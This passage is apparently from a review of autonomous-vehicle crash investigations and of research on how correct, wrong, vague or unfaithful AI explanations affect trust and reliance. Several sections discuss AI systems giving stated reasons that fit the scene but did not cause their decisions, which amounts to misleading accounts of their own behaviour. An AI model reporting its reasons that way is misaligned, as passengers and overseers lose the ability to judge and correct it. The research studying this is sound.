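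Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its type. For example, it expected a vehicle to continue along its lane. But whenever the type changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It also gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as standing still. The log for the woman reads as follows:

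| Seconds before impact | Type | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the same two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
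| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Each time the software relabeled the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

Avoiding the pedestrian now required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, the most that Uber allowed. In such emergencies, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at about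 39 mph.

Removing only the delay would probably not have saved her. The braking needed already exceeded the limit at 1.2 seconds, so the car would only have begun the same gentle slowdown a second earlier. Anyone can work this out from the recorded values and the rules.

The log does not show why the software chose these labels. In one passage, the NTSB says the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from crosswalks. But elsewhere in the report, the NTSB says the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing there. The missing goal helps explain the wrong predictions, but not why the software labeled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

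The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no such activity, and phone records showed that she was streaming a video. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor management of safety risks among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Software faults could still have been causes too, since correcting any one of several things might have prevented the crash.

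### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco intersection and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause and published a redacted version of Exponent's review in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

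The taxi's software had correctly tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian, but its planning did not account for a collision between them. The taxi started braking only 0.25 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that, to avoid hitting her, the taxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was about when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

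By Exponent's figures, the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, which suggests that the taxi could have stopped in time by braking within about 2.1 seconds of the first collision. Exponent estimates that human drivers usually take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so most people would probably have braked too late.

The taxi's decision to move off again had a longer chain of causes:

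1. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate the collision could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane.
2. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, and recorded a side collision.
3. Under Cruise's rules, this led the taxi to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the place where it had stopped.
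5. The taxi drove on, reaching 7.7 mph, until one rear wheel fell out of step with the others and the software stopped the car because of the apparent fault.

Exponent says the root cause was that the software misclassified the crash as a side collision, and it calls the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have had a similar effect. If the software had recorded a frontal collision, the taxi would have made an emergency stop, and if the map had been right, it would probably have stayed where it was.

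Exponent also ruled out misclassification of the woman as a cause. The software had repeatedly lost its classification of her as a pedestrian, but this did not affect what the taxi did next, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle in the same way.

### Records, rules and reruns

The two investigations used similar evidence:

| Step | Uber | Cruise | What it provides |
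|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sensor data | Laser, radar and video data | Laser and video data | A record |
| Recorded intermediate judgments | "Bicycle", "standing still" | "Side collision" | A record |
| Rules linking judgments to actions | Brake hard only if it prevents the collision | Pull over after a side collision | Knowledge of how the system works |
| Replay or calculation with something changed | Volvo's emergency braking switched on; newer software | Earlier braking | An intervention, simulated or calculated |

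The records show what happened and in what order, but a judgment logged just before an action may have had no effect on it. To find out whether it did, investigators can use the software's rules, which are equations of a structural causal model, to calculate what a different judgment would have led to. These calculations are correct only if the software ran as documented, which investigators can check by rerunning it.

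To test the effect of a single change, Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with the car's built-in automatic emergency braking switched on. Uber had disabled this braking whenever its own system was driving. In 20 simulations that varied the woman's speed and direction, the car avoided her 17 times and hit her at less than 10 mph the other three times. The simulations assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a steady speed. However, when the British organization Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

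The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a different test, in which Uber fed the sensor data recorded in the crash into software from six months later, September 2018. The new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before that moment. But this version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, no longer delayed emergency braking, and included other changes, so the test doesn't show which change made the difference. To find out, Uber would have had to test the changes separately and in combination.

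Replaying recorded data gives good evidence of when the new software would have started braking, but not of what would have happened next. Once the car brakes, it is no longer where it was during the recording, so its sensors would have picked up a different scene. To work out the outcome, engineers have to simulate the street as well, as Volvo did.

### Networks without readable stages

The stage of Uber's software that predicted paths used the label "bicycle" as an input. An end-to-end network may have no such variable. Even a system with separate stages can contain a network that is hard to interpret. Cruise used one to predict how objects would move, and Exponent's published review reports some of the network's predictions without explaining how it arrived at them.

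If a car driven by an end-to-end network crashed, investigators would still have the sensor data. They could edit out the pedestrian and run the network again to test whether the pedestrian's presence in the data affected the decision. But they would have no logged judgments or written rules to examine.

If such a network had been driving in Tempe and had not braked, it might have confused the woman with a parked vehicle, recognized her but predicted that she would stop, or predicted her path correctly but planned a bad response. Each fault needs a different repair, yet all three could produce the same path for the car. Editing the network's activations might help tell the faults apart, but several explanations of the network's behavior can fit the results.

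A driving model's log might contain a stated reason, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is crossing". This would look much like the labels in Uber's log, but Uber's software used its labels to predict the paths of the objects it detected. Experiments on driving models have found that stated reasons often have little influence on the path the model plans. Investigators should therefore treat a stated reason only as a record of the model's output until they have tested whether it affected the planned path.

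Investigators could run that test on the crash by replaying the stored images and editing the sentence as Manalu and colleagues did. If the path stayed the same, the sentence would not explain why the car failed to brake, though it might still be a clue to what the model had detected.

### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

One recent investigation involves a recorded exchange in words between a car and a remote assistant. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

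The wrong answer is a likely cause, because the car had stopped and did not move again until it received that answer. But five other vehicles also passed the bus, and their movement might have affected the software. Replaying the scene with the answer "Yes" would help show whether the wrong answer made the car move. The NTSB's preliminary account describes no such replay and does not yet give a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

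Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, that on November 17, 2025 it had finished a software update meant to fix the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has now opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to NHTSA's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update.

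The software update targeted a suspected cause, and later incidents show that it did not remove every cause, though it may have removed some. The total number of incidents is not public. Even if most happened after the update, the rate may not have risen, because Waymo may have driven more miles after the update than before it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. A software update might also not prevent a remote assistant from giving the wrong answer.

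On January 23, 2026, another Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl who had come out quickly from between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. Her injuries were minor. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) used video from the car and a school surveillance camera to establish that the car had been traveling at 17 mph and had braked. This preliminary report does not yet include when the software detected the girl or how it classified her, and that kind of information explained much of the Tempe crash.

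In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Investigators first had to establish whether the driver or the software was controlling the car. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. As in Tempe, the evidence contradicted the driver's account.

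Records often show only that an automated system was on during a crash, which doesn't establish that the system caused it. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three deadly crashes in which partly redacted federal records list Tesla's driver assistance as engaged. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes cars that stopped completely on freeways before other vehicles hit them. To find the cause, investigators would need to know why the cars stopped and whether they would have stopped with the system off.

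### Selected cases and company data

Investigators study few crashes, and they choose them because something went wrong. NHTSA opened its first inquiry into Waymo and school buses after one media report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*), and its Santa Monica inquiry after Waymo itself reported the collision (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). NHTSA might never have learned of the same mistakes on an empty street.

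Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. On those trips, the software may often have changed an object's label several times without causing harm, and one crash cannot show how often this happened. An investigation can therefore explain a crash without showing how likely the same fault is to cause another, or whether the car is more dangerous than a human driver.

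Much of the evidence also comes from the company under investigation. The NTSB built its timeline from the data summary and playback that Uber provided, and employees of Uber and Volvo belonged to the NTSB group that examined the automation. Investigators could confirm the car's speed and other movements from Volvo's own recording modules, but those modules did not record the labels and predicted paths.

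Exponent also relied on data from Cruise and says it cannot guarantee that the data were accurate or complete. Cruise says Exponent's findings are consistent with its own internal analysis, but this is limited confirmation because both used the same data. A separate review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the review does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

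Quinn Emanuel's review shows that a company's choice of which part of a recording to release can affect whom people blame. On the night of the crash, Cruise showed journalists a genuine video that ended before the taxi hit the woman. Anyone who saw only that video would have blamed the Nissan's driver for all of her injuries. Cruise's leaders did not yet know that the taxi had dragged her, but they did not correct the public account after they found out. The day after the crash, Cruise tried to show regulators the full 45-second video in meetings. Poor internet connections probably kept some of them from seeing it properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging.

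## How wrong explanations change passengers' trust

Unlike crash investigators, who can compare a car's explanation with its logs, passengers can only compare it with what they see through the windshield, which limits the mistakes they can notice.

Early researchers tested which correct messages help people most. In 2015, Jeamin Koo and colleagues published a simulator study that compared messages about what the car was doing (which they called "how" messages), messages about why, and both together. According to *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025), people drove more safely when they received both, but they preferred the "why" messages alone.

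In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues showed 270 people short simulated drives with no explanation, a factual one or a more emotional one. Average trust was slightly higher with an explanation than without, by 0.16 points for the factual version and 0.27 points for the emotional one. The experiment did not include wrong explanations, but other studies have. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on in-car assistants, lists correctness among the factors that affect how people rate a car's explanations, along with perceived risk, timing, culture and driving difficulty.

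### The same driving with different explanations

Kaufman and colleagues kept the driving the same and changed only the words. They made simulated videos, 10 to 30 seconds long, of a self-driving car that always drove safely and lawfully. In one scene, for example, it slowed for a pedestrian, and in another it avoided a driver who cut in. Each of the 232 participants watched nine scenes, three times each. Every time, the dashboard displayed a message and a voice read it aloud. The messages for one scene were:

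- Accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong about why: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- Wrong about what and why: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on the car or take control. The team later dropped three of its 27 scenes because the car's driving in them had not been perfect. These are the averages for the rest:

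| | Accurate | Wrong about why | Wrong about what and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The pattern was similar in every scene. People unsurprisingly disliked wrong explanations, but they also had less confidence in the car's driving ability, which the researchers had not expected because the driving was identical.

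The fall in confidence may be reasonable. A passenger who hears "cyclist" when a pedestrian is crossing cannot tell whether the planner made the same mistake. If it did, the mistake was harmless this time, but on another occasion the car might predict that someone on foot will move as fast as a bicycle. If a separate program wrote the message, the mistake is not evidence about the driving. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanation and driving systems, so that passengers know the car can still drive when its explanations fail. They add that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

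Some of the messages that were wrong about both parts described a maneuver that would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out. Confidence in the car's driving was 0.45 points lower after these messages than after the others, and satisfaction was 0.46 points lower. Comfort was 0.38 points lower. This last difference was not statistically significant, but the paper's discussion presents it as a finding.

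Participants also rated how risky and how difficult each scene was. In riskier scenes, they were less comfortable, less confident in the car and less willing to rely on it. But they were more willing to rely on it in more difficult scenes, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves.

A wrong "why" reduced comfort and confidence less in riskier scenes, and reduced comfort more in difficult ones. The smaller drop in comfort in risky scenes does not seem to be because comfort there was already too low to fall much further. Messages that were wrong about both parts would then have shown the same pattern, and they did not. The effects of risk and difficulty are hard to separate because there were only 24 scenes, and the risky ones were usually also the difficult ones.

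The experiment has several other limits. People watched videos and gave ratings, with nothing at stake and no car to take over. Their average age was 23.6, and 74% were women. Each person saw three versions of the same scene, and being able to compare them makes a wrong message easier to spot. Every version included an explanation, so the results do not show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. The experiment by Jin and colleagues can't answer that question either, because it used different scenes and measures.

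The damage may also be temporary. The team measured participants' general trust in self-driving cars before and after the session and found no overall change, even though two-thirds of the explanations they had seen were wrong. However, participants felt afterwards that they understood less about why such cars make their decisions.

### The dilemma of detail

A message that mentions a cyclist is wrong if the car braked for a pedestrian, but "Braking for a road user" would be correct in either case. Daniel Omeiza and colleagues at Oxford compared detailed and vague explanations in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset.

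Two papers report the work. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, compare a drive with vague explanations and a drive with detailed ones. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, add a third drive, in which detailed explanations exposed many errors. Each drive lasted about four minutes:

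- Vague: the car called every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle".
- Detailed, few errors: one of the 22 explanations was wrong, because it called a car a van.
- Detailed, many errors: 12 of the 24 explanations were wrong. For example, the car announced that it was moving because a traffic light was switched off, when the light was green.

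The errors never affected the driving. During the drives, passengers could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. After each drive, they answered questions on a seven-point scale.

| Average | Vague | Detailed, few errors | Detailed, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Thoughts of taking over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
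| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The two papers almost certainly describe the same people. Both had 39 participants, 28 men and 11 women. In both, 28 participants had a driving license, two had experience of self-driving cars and six had used a headset for driving before. The averages for the two drives they share are identical to two decimal places. The 2023 paper also gives average ranks above 2 for some ratings, which is impossible when people rank only two drives. Neither paper mentions the overlap, but they are best counted as one experiment.

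This matters for the main finding of the 2023 paper, that detailed explanations prompted more thoughts of taking over than vague ones. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, was 0.037. The later paper multiplies its p-values by three because it compares three drives. The same correction would raise 0.037 to about 0.11, above the usual limit of 0.05. The later paper does find significantly more thoughts of taking over in the drive with many errors than in the drive with vague explanations.

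The evidence on anxiety is stronger. Passengers were significantly more anxious when detailed explanations exposed many errors than in either of the other drives. The data did not support the team's other prediction, that passengers would also feel safer with vague explanations. Passengers felt almost equally safe with vague explanations and with detailed ones that had a single error. Feelings of safety differed by about a point between the vague drive and the one with many errors. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only 39 people, that is weak evidence that there was no effect.

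The preprint's abstract nevertheless links vague explanations to lower feelings of safety, a difference of 0.04 points. The abstract of the 2025 journal version, *A transparency paradox?*, reports only that vague explanations did not make passengers safer.

Vague explanations can preserve trust by hiding faults. In this experiment, the errors were only in the explanations, but the vague explanations would have sounded nearly the same if the car had actually misidentified half of what it saw. It would still have said "vehicle" if it mistook a car for a van, and "traffic sign" if it thought a green light was off. Passengers could still have noticed if it mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist, because under the team's rules it would have said "vehicle" instead of "road user". Overall, passengers would probably have been about as calm in a car that often misidentified things as in one that rarely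 did.

After the drive with vague explanations, one passenger said "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding" of its surroundings, because the explanations were correct. But they were correct because they gave so little detail. Other passengers found them confusing, and one began to doubt the car's actions because it never mentioned the color of the lights.

Hiding a fault can be dangerous. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept changing its label for the woman. If the car had read these labels aloud, an attentive operator could have realized that the software was failing to identify what was in front of the car. The message "Object ahead" would have been true throughout, but it would not have alerted the operator to that failure.

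Exposing every fault can also be dangerous. A passenger who grabs the wheel because the car called a van a bus may cause a crash that the car would have avoided. Ideally, a car would reveal only the faults that could affect its driving, but developers do not always know in advance which those are. Omeiza and colleagues recommend adapting explanations to different people's needs, since engineers and remote operators can use details that might only worry a passenger. The developer would then decide which faults passengers hear about, and would have a commercial interest in keeping them calm.

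### What passengers like and what they ask

Researchers have also studied which explanations people prefer, without planting any errors. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues built a dataset called HEADD. They asked 54 people to watch short animations of traffic seen from above and explain what one car did. Different prompts covered the car's goal, what influenced it, and changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

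The best predictor of high ratings for quality and trust was how much an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions. In one scene, the car turned right and waited for two pedestrians. An explanation that it did so to obey the law and keep them safe scored 4.8 for quality, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06. Longer explanations also scored higher. The ratings did not depend on whether the writers had thought a person or a computer was driving.

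The same people judged both how much each explanation mentioned goals and how good it was, so liking an explanation may have led some of them to see more purpose in it. The effect was much smaller when the researchers compared explanations by the question their writers had answered. Explanations written in answer to the question about goals scored only about 0.1 points higher for quality than those written in answer to the question about changes to the scene, and trust differed little.

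The writers had seen only the animations, so they could not know how any driving software had reached its decisions. The raters judged how plausible the explanations were. To measure trust, the researchers asked people whether an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car, and those who found it satisfying tended to agree. An explanation about keeping pedestrians safe would presumably be rated just as highly if the car braked only for painted stripes, but it would then mislead passengers about when to trust the car.

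Passengers also want to know things that they cannot check by looking at the road. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 17 people driving videos and let them put questions to what they believed was a self-driving car. They asked more than 300, which the researchers sorted into five groups:

| Subject | Share of questions | Example |
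|---|---|---|
| Repairing trust after something went wrong | 23.9% | Could the car have avoided the crash? |
| What the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | How often can it detect road signs? |
| Diagnosing what happened | 18.5% | Did the rain affect the braking? |
| Contesting a decision | 18.5% | Why did it move forward with a car in front? |
| The car's situation and condition | 15.5% | Are the sensors working? |

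In a second experiment, with 83 people, a language model answered the questions. About 95% of its answers about the scene in the video were correct, because the researchers had given it a description of the scene. Most questions were about other things, such as how self-driving cars work, and only about 50% to 60% of those answers were correct. Passengers can look outside to check whether a light was green, but they have no similar way to check an answer about how the car detects road signs.

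### False reasons that fit the scene

The experiments by Kaufman, Omeiza and their colleagues tested whether explanations matched the road. The researchers wrote or edited the messages, so they could not test whether a message matched what had produced a driving model's decision. The two can come apart in both directions. Suppose a car brakes at a crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it:

| Display | What made the car brake | Fits the road? | Faithful? |
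|---|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian ahead" | The pedestrian | Yes | Yes |
| "Cyclist ahead" | The pedestrian, whom the model took for a cyclist | No | Yes |
| "Pedestrian ahead" | The painted stripes | Yes | No |
| "Cyclist ahead" | The painted stripes | No | No |

Passengers can check only whether the display matches what they see on the road. The evidence from Kaufman and colleagues suggests that they would trust the car less if it displayed "cyclist ahead", even if that accurately reported what the model had detected. They would have no reason to object to "pedestrian ahead", even if the car had ignored the pedestrian and braked for the stripes. Yet the car that brakes for stripes is probably more dangerous, because it would not stop for someone crossing where there are none.

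Feedback from passengers could make this problem worse. Developers who correct the explanations that passengers complain about will remove those that conflict with what passengers see on the road and leave the false ones that fit it. The easiest way to please passengers might be to generate the captions with an accurate object detector that has no connection to the planner. The captions would nearly always fit the scene, regardless of why the car braked.

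Driving models such as AutoVLA already produce text that fits their behavior without doing much to cause it. No driving study seems to have tested how such text affects passengers' trust, though one may exist. The experiments by Molaei and colleagues come closest. They showed participants videos from a study of ordinary human drivers but told them that the car was driving itself. In the second experiment, they took experts' written accounts of the human drivers' actions and retold them in the first person, as if the car were speaking. The accounts fit the videos but could not be true of an AI's decisions, because no AI had made any.

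In one exchange, the car explained that it had got too close to the vehicle ahead because its attention had been on communication. That distraction was apparently a human driver's. In the first experiment, a participant who received a similar answer asked why server communication should take priority over events outside the car. The participant was challenging the car's priorities but treating the false reason as real. Participants who read the retold accounts scored higher on a quiz about the scenes (median 65) than people who had only watched the videos (median 57). The quiz tested what had happened on the road, so by this measure the false accounts improved their understanding. The researchers did not measure trust.

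Research outside driving gives some reason to expect that passengers would believe wrong explanations. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to overtrust explanations from systems that seem transparent. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem were the most likely to accept a wrong answer with a short explanation.

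### What a test would need

To test how false explanations that fit the scene affect trust, researchers would need a car whose decisions have known causes. They could program one simulated car to brake for pedestrians and another to brake for the painted stripes of a crosswalk, then choose a route where every crosswalk has a pedestrian on it and nobody crosses anywhere else. Both cars would drive identically and could display "pedestrian ahead" at every stop, but that would be the real reason for braking only in the first car.

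Asking passengers to rate the two cars at this point would be useless, because they would have seen and heard exactly the same things. The researchers would have to find out what passengers do when the difference matters, for example when someone steps into the road away from any crosswalk. Before that happens, they could divide the passengers of the car that brakes for stripes into three groups:

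- One group sees "pedestrian ahead" at each stop, which fits the scene but is false.
- One group sees "crosswalk markings ahead", which is the real reason.
- One group sees no explanation.

If the passengers who saw "pedestrian ahead" braked later than those who saw no explanation, the false reason would have made them less safe. The group that saw the real reason would show how much a faithful explanation helps. Some of them might work out that the car would not stop for a person in the middle of the block, but others might not. The researchers could ask all three groups beforehand where they expect the car to stop, to separate people who misunderstood the car from those who understood it but reacted too slowly.

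The simulator would need a working brake, since the passengers in the Oxford experiment could not take over. Each participant should see only one kind of explanation, so that nobody can identify the false one by comparison, and the sample should include more older people than the one Kaufman and colleagues used. The study would also need some drives in the car that brakes for pedestrians. Without them, passengers who refused to rely on the car and braked at every opportunity would appear to have judged it perfectly.

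## How explanations change reliance on AI advice

The driving experiments mostly collected ratings because their participants had no car to take over. In other fields, researchers can measure reliance directly. They record what a person decides before and after seeing an AI's advice, then compare both decisions with the known correct answer.

### How experiments measure reliance

Suppose a bank tests a lending model on old applications, so it already knows who repaid. A loan officer reads each application and decides whether she would approve it. She then sees the model's recommendation, with or without an explanation, and makes a final decision. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use three measures for the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first:

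- Switch rate: how often the person changes to the AI's answer.
- Over-reliance: how often the person changes to the AI's answer when the AI is wrong.
- Under-reliance: how often the person does not change to the AI's answer when the AI is right.

The officer's first decision, the advice and her final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) lists them and notes that researchers can count them wherever they know all three and the right answer. Counting each pattern separately matters because a higher switch rate can mean better or worse decisions.

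Suppose the officer and the model disagree about 100 applications, and the model is right about 60 of them. Without explanations, she switches to the model's answer half the time, whether it is right or wrong, so she gets 50 right. With explanations, she switches 80% of the time in both cases. She now gets 56 right, but she is no better at spotting the model's mistakes, and her over-reliance has risen from 50% to 80%. If the model had been right about only 40, the same explanations would have reduced her correct decisions from 50 to 44. More agreement is therefore not a benefit in itself, and even higher accuracy may only mean that the model was usually right. Explanations help her judge the advice only if they widen the gap between how often she follows right advice and how often she follows wrong advice.

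Many studies measure only trust, usually with a questionnaire. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made loan decisions with AI help. Their average trust rating was 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones, and novices reacted most to whether an explanation was present. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found a smaller rise, from 3.41 to 3.99, among people using AI to review software.

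Averages like these do not show whether people trusted the right advice. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI-written answers, first without explanations and then with them. People's trust did not always match the quality of the answers. Citing sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions.

### Explanations that people barely read

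Malin Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that explanations with no real content could still raise people's trust. In 2021, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models. The clinicians saw heat maps that could have revealed the bias, but it still affected their diagnoses.

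In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants saw data such as grades and debts, made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. They never learned whether they had been right. The AI's suggestion was correct for 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw how much each piece of data mattered, shown as colored highlighting, a bar chart or text.

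With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the AI's own 73%. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it:

| Group | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

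Text explanations were very persuasive to people without AI experience, but these people followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. Experienced people apparently did even worse with bar charts, following wrong advice slightly more often than right advice.

Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences between the smaller groups, so those figures are only descriptive. They did test how text explanations affected switching overall. Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 for people without AI experience and by about 1.8 for people with it. The first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 22. The team tested text and bar charts in a later round than the other two conditions and with a different AI. These differences may account for part of the effect.

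People often paid little attention to the explanations. In the later round, the team hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, which gave them little reason to read the explanation. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them, and in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

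### Reasoning traces and arguments for an answer

Language models can explain their answers at much greater length. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested whether such explanations help people spot wrong answers. The researchers gave 125 high school graduates exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. They chose problems that most participants could not solve, so that participants would need the explanations. Each person judged eight answers, usually without first giving their own.

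Each group of 25 saw different material alongside the answers. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces before its answer, and another saw a summary of the trace. Two groups saw arguments written after the answer. One of these groups saw only arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in points |
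|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the paper's results, people who saw traces accepted many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones, so they distinguished the two about as well as people who saw two-sided arguments. This does not support the abstract's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are right. According to the abstract, one-sided arguments have the same effect, and only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but by less than they raised acceptance of right ones.

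People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments. This is weak evidence that such arguments work better, because each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, and the seven-point difference from the group with no explanation could easily be due to chance.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. However, they judged only 55.8% of the answers correctly when they found the trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they didn't. People may have taken a trace that seemed clear as a sign that the answer was right, or they may have rated a trace as helpful because they already believed the answer.

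### Explanations alongside the evidence

People can check advice more directly if they can see the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with an AI verdict of true or false and the AI's level of certainty. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, then either use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research.

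The group that saw reasons for the AI's verdict used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the group that saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty and 35.5% for the group that saw only the verdict and the certainty score. The groups used right verdicts between 71% and 76% of the time. The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on reliance.

Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helped people judge the AI well, regardless of which explanation they saw. This is plausible because almost everyone opened at least one document. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show what people would have done without it.

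Explanations reduced how much people checked. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. The explanations quoted the documents, so some people may have felt they had seen enough. People who read the documents did not always judge them well. Some found documents more credible because they contained statistics, although the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

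The paper reports that people with more trust in the AI followed its advice more often across the whole sample, but less often within each of the three groups. The differences between the groups in how often they followed the advice were too small to explain this reversal, so one of the results may be an error.

### An adviser that is always wrong

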